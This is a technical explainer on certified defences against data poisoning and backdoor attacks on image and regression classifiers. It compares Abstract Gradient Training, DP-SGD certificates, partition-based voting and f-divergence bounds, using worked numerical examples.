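In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of certificate. A prediction is certified correct if every permitted attack leaves it correct, and certified stable if every permitted attack leaves it the same, right or wrong. Stability is useful to a defender whose data may already be poisoned, because undoing an attack of k replacements also takes k replacements. If a prediction is stable against k replacements, the clean data would have produced the same prediction.

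### Following an interval through training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced the method called Abstract Gradient Training. Nobody can train a model on every possible poisoned dataset, so the method tracks the range of values that each parameter could have reached:

1. Fix the starting parameters, the order of the examples, and settings such as the learning rate. Each parameter's range begins as a single value.
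2. For each example in the next batch, find the lowest and highest value that each entry of its gradient could take, given the current parameter ranges.
3. Combine these into the lowest and highest possible average gradient, allowing for k poisons in the batch.
4. Update the ranges. The highest possible gradient gives the new lower end of each range, and the lowest possible gradient gives the new upper end.
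5. Repeat until training ends, then compute the range of the network's score for each class on the target. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the prediction is certified.

Step 2 uses interval arithmetic. If a weight is between 1 and 2 and its input is between 3 and 4, their product is between 3 and 8. The method carries such ranges forward through the layers to bound the network's outputs, then backward to bound the gradients.

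If the attacker can only flip labels or change pixels slightly, interval arithmetic also bounds the gradients of the poisons, and the victim can train as usual. But if the attacker can substitute arbitrary examples, their gradients can be arbitrarily large, so the ranges become infinite. Sosnin and colleagues therefore require clipping, which truncates every entry of each example's gradient to between −τ and τ (they write κ for τ). The k substituted examples then contribute between −kτ and kτ to each entry of the gradient sum.

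The substituted examples also displace k real ones, and the calculation assumes that the attacker removes whichever real examples help most. For a batch of n, the lowest and highest possible values of each entry of the average gradient are

lowest = (1/n) · (sum of the n − k smallest lower limits − kτ)

highest = (1/n) · (sum of the n − k largest upper limits + kτ)

For example, take a model with one parameter w, which starts at 0. Its four training examples have labels y of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and each has the gradient w − y. The learning rate is 0.4, τ is 1, and the attacker may replace one example. The model classifies the target correctly as long as w is positive.

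On clean data, the gradients are −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.8. Their average is −0.5, so the update moves w to 0.2. To push w as high as possible, the attacker replaces the first example with one whose gradient is −1, which changes the average to −0.7 and moves w to 0.28. To push w as low as possible, the attacker replaces the last example with one whose gradient is 1, which changes the average to −0.05 and moves w to 0.02. So w must be between 0.02 and 0.28, which certifies the target after one update.

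A second update on the same four examples gives a range for w from −0.044 to 0.554. The certificate is lost because this range includes negative values, even though no attack can bring w below 0.034. The method took the lowest possible w, 0.02, and subtracted a step based on the highest possible gradient. No single training run can combine the two, because that gradient occurs when w is 0.28.

The loss in this example is convex, so the clean examples bring different training runs closer together. Each update multiplies the gap between two runs by 0.7 if they use the same three clean examples. Interval arithmetic multiplies that gap by 1.3 instead, so the ranges keep growing even when the real differences level off.

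Sosnin and colleagues describe two more sources of slack. The method picks the worst k examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to use the same k for all of them. It also allows k poisons in every batch, even if there are only k in the whole dataset. A typical CIFAR-10 run has 391 batches per epoch, so the calculation allows for 391 times as many poisoned gradients as k poisons would produce. The researchers found that meaningful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer epochs.

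### Capping each entry or the whole gradient

DP-SGD limits the length of an example's whole gradient, whereas Abstract Gradient Training limits each entry separately. With C = 1, DP-SGD shortens the gradient (3, 0.5) to about (0.99, 0.16) without changing its direction. Abstract Gradient Training with τ = 1 truncates it to (1, 0.5), which turns it by about 17 degrees. An attacker who has aligned the poisons' gradients would need to account for this change in direction.

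Limiting each entry can still leave the whole gradient long. With a million parameters and τ = 1, a truncated gradient can have a length of 1,000. Guaranteeing a length of at most 1 would require τ = 0.001, which would also truncate every entry in the clean gradients whose magnitude exceeds 0.001.

Truncation also changes the margin condition for two-class linear classifiers, replacing C times the length of the target's feature vector with τ times the sum of the absolute values of its features. If the target has 100 features of 0.5 each, the vector's length is 5 but the sum is 50, so τ has to be a tenth of C to give the same protection.

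A certificate computed for truncated gradients does not apply to a model trained with ordinary per-example clipping. The method could be adapted, because a gradient of length at most C also has no entry larger than C. But the calculation would then allow a poisoned example to contribute C to every entry at once, giving a gradient far longer than clipping permits. It would also have to bound the ratio C/‖g‖ for every clean example. Sosnin and colleagues chose truncation because it suits interval arithmetic better, so their guarantees don't cover the form of clipping that Hong and colleagues tested.

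### What Abstract Gradient Training has certified

To measure how loose the ranges are, Sosnin and colleagues trained a ten-parameter classifier on 128 points forming two crescents and let the attacker flip one label. They could try every flip and compare the results with the computed ranges. Interval arithmetic took about two seconds. Solving the whole training run exactly, as a single optimisation problem, took 54 minutes. The exact ranges were 22 times narrower in total, and each limit was reached by some label flip. But exact solutions are hard to scale, so all the larger tests used interval arithmetic.

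| Data | Trained part of the model | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Network with one hidden layer of 50 units | Limited changes to inputs or labels | Informative error bounds with up to 10,000 altered examples |
| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | Last layer of a small convolutional network | Wrong labels only | Certified accuracy above that of the pre-trained model with fewer than about 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |
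| Retinal scans, normal or abnormal | Same | Pixel changes above 0.02 | Certified accuracy below that of the pre-trained model at about 500 altered images |
| Road images, steering angle | Fully connected layers of a driving network | Limited changes to labels | Error bounds that worsen as more labels change |

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are certified correct. In the retinal test, the model was pre-trained without images of one disease, then fine-tuned on images of that disease, some of which were poisoned. Once certified accuracy drops below the pre-trained model's accuracy, the defender can no longer prove that fine-tuning on the suspect data was worthwhile. These figures are averages over test inputs, so some predictions lose their certificates sooner than others.

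Training with interval arithmetic typically took less than twice as long. The method does not require clipping when the attacker can make only limited changes, so clipping need not reduce accuracy in that case. In the retinal test, however, Sosnin and colleagues report that raising τ can improve certified accuracy but reduce ordinary accuracy. One would expect the opposite, since a higher τ gives poisons more influence and leaves more of the clean gradients intact. The statement would make sense if it referred to lowering τ.

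Clipping is essential when an attacker can substitute arbitrary examples, but none of the paper's poisoning case studies allows this. A demonstration on 3,000 points arranged in crescents allows it. Substitution left a larger region of inputs without a certificate than the other attacks did, as expected for the least restricted attacker. The model was a logistic regression with about ten parameters, which is much simpler than a deep network trained from scratch on photographs.

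### Certificates from noisy training

With DP-SGD, a certificate concerns the probability of each prediction, because retraining with fresh noise gives a different model each time and these models may disagree about the target. The defender trains many models and uses the label they predict most often. The certificate guarantees that this label would still be the most common after k changes to the training data.

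The group-privacy argument of Ma and colleagues also limits how far the changes can lower a label's probability, p. With δ included, the new probability is at least

e^(−ε) · (p − δ)

Here ε and δ must cover all k changes together. If the bound is above ½, the label is still the most common one. With more than two classes, the defender can also use the runner-up's probability to get a stronger certificate.

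With δ = 0, the certificate requires an ε below 0.69 even if every model agrees, because e^(−0.69) is about ½. At ε = 0.1 per change, group privacy therefore allows at most six changes. But a run of DP-SGD satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, with δ shrinking as ε grows. The defender may use whichever pair gives the highest bound. The curve of these pairs is called a privacy profile.

*Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to certify individual predictions. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) reports that Liu and colleagues did this by extending the theorem of Ma and colleagues with a better group-privacy analysis. The improvement comes from the random batches, since a poison directly affects a step only when it is in the batch.

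According to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (Saxena and colleagues, 2026), the analysis by Liu and colleagues contains an error. It relies on a theorem that assumes k changes together can shift the clipped gradient sum by at most C. Clipping guarantees this bound only for a single change, so k poisoned examples in the same batch can shift the sum by kC. The certificates therefore overstate the robustness that has been proved.

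Saxena and colleagues derive a corrected bound that treats any batch containing at least one of the k poisons as if it contained all k. If each example enters a batch with probability γ, the batch contains at least one poison with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^k. Assuming that such a batch contains all k is equivalent to dividing the noise multiplier by k, so for ten poisons a noise multiplier of 3 becomes 0.3.

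The corrected version is safe but very pessimistic. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and an average batch of 128, γ is about 0.0026, so a batch that contains any of the ten poisons contains exactly one about 99% of the time. Saxena and colleagues also give a sharper analysis, which weights each possible number of poisons by its probability and computes the privacy profile of the whole run numerically.

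They tested it on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on MNIST or CIFAR-10, with C = 1 and a noise multiplier of 3. They kept the network's batch normalisation layers but froze them, so that the layers used stored averages and no example affected another's gradient. In their tests this gave much better accuracy than group normalisation. The certificate covers poisons in the fine-tuning data only, not those in ImageNet.

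Saxena and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than the earlier analysis on both datasets. They plot certified accuracy against the number of added or removed examples without listing the values. But they also give an approximation for estimating how many changes their CIFAR-10 settings can withstand.

Over T steps, the average shift from k poisons is at most kγCT in total, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of σC√T. Dividing one by the other gives the shift in standard deviations:

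s = k · γ · √T / σ

For 8 epochs of CIFAR-10, T is 3,125 and s is about 0.048 for each change. If 99% of models give the target the right label, a shift of less than 2.33 standard deviations leaves the probability above ½, so the certificate covers about 48 changes. At 90% it covers about 26, and at 60% only 5. Training for 15 epochs instead of 8 would lower the number covered at 99% from about 48 to about 35.

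The clipping norm C cancels out of this formula because DP-SGD scales its noise with C. Lowering C at a fixed noise multiplier therefore strengthens the certificate only if more of the models then classify the target correctly.

Replacing an image counts as two changes, so 48 changes correspond to 24 clean-label poisons, far below the usual budget of 500. However, the certificate also covers poisons with any pixels and any labels.

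These certificates also require a lot of computation. Even if every model predicts the same label for the target, the defender needs about 300 models to show with 95% confidence that the label's probability is at least 99%. The certificate applies to the most common prediction across models. If the defender deploys a single noisy model, the calculation gives only a probability. If a label's clean probability is 99%, replacing 12 images could lower it to about 88%.

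### Voting among separately trained models

Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, limits how many models a poisoned example can affect, not how much it can change each one. The defender divides the training data into N separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its part, provided that altering an example doesn't move it to another part. The method assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every affected model, so training needs neither clipping nor noise.

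Suppose 80 of 100 models give the target the right label and the other 20 agree on a wrong one. Each poison can move at most one vote from the right label to the wrong one, which narrows the lead of 60 by 2. The right label therefore still wins after 29 poisons. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models can withstand only 49 poisons.

The table compares how many replaced examples this method and DP-SGD can each certify for a two-class problem. The DP-SGD figures use the approximation above with 8 epochs of CIFAR-10.

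| Share of models with the right label | DP-SGD | Deep Partition Aggregation, 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 9 |
| 90% | 13 | 39 |
| 99% | 24 | 48 |

Partitioning certifies robustness to more poisons than DP-SGD does for the same share of votes, but the two methods usually produce different shares for a given target. With 100 parts, each model trains on 500 CIFAR-10 images, while each DP-SGD model trains on all 50,000 with clipped gradients and added noise. Dividing the data further raises the number of votes but leaves each model less training data.

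Partitioning also had higher certified accuracy than Abstract Gradient Training in every case that Sosnin and colleagues tested on MNIST with an attacker who flips labels. They compared their method with published results for an ensemble of 3,000 models, each trained on about 20 images. The ensemble took about 20 hours to train and needed 3,000 times the memory of a single model, while Abstract Gradient Training took only a few seconds. To get useful ranges with ten classes, Sosnin and colleagues first had to reduce each image to 32 features.

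### Certificates for backdoors

Against a backdoor attack, a certificate also has to cover the trigger that the attacker adds to the test input. Saxena and colleagues do this by adding random noise to the test input and combining its privacy profile with that of the training method. For Deep Partition Aggregation, the combined profile is

δ(ε) = k/N + (1 − k/N) · δ_noise(ε)

If we pick one of the N models at random, the chance that a poison has reached it is k/N. If none has, only the trigger can affect the prediction, and the noise limits the trigger's effect.

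Rose and Oprea offer a more general method. Their attacker has four separate limits, which cover the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The defender trains many models, each on a random sample of the data with noise added to the features and labels, and also adds noise to the test input. An f-divergence then measures how much an attack could change the distribution of these noisy samples. For distributions P and Q, it is

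D_f(P‖Q) = the average of f(P/Q) over samples from Q

where f is any convex function with f(1) = 0. The defender can bound the divergence for the sampling and for each kind of noise separately, then combine the bounds.

Total variation, a simple f-divergence, is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Suppose each model trains on 500 random draws from 50,000 images, ten of which the attacker has replaced. About 9.5% of these training sets contain at least one poisoned image, so the attack can change the probability of any label by at most 9.5 percentage points. The correct label is safe if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 19 points.

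Adding noise to the pixels reduces the required lead if the attacker can make only small changes. Suppose pixel values are between 0 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the attacker's changes to an image have an L2 norm of at most 0.5. A noisy poison is then hard to distinguish from the noisy original, because the total variation distance between them is at most 0.38. Once this distance is weighted by how often poisons appear in a sample, a lead of 7.4 points is enough. If the attacker can also add a trigger with an L2 norm of 0.25 to the test input, the required lead rises to 47 points, so the small trigger matters much more here than the ten poisons.

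The same noise would give almost no protection against clean-label attacks at the usual limit of 16/255 per pixel, which allows a change of L2 length up to about 3.5 in a CIFAR-10 image. The defender would have to rely on the random sampling or add much stronger noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Rose and Oprea use divergences that can give tighter results than total variation, and show that several earlier certificates are special cases of their framework. They also give what they describe as the first certificates for random sampling combined with Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise, against attackers who can change each example only by a limited amount. Their attacker can replace training examples but cannot add or delete any. The method randomises the data without changing the training algorithm, so it applies to any model and does not require gradient clipping.
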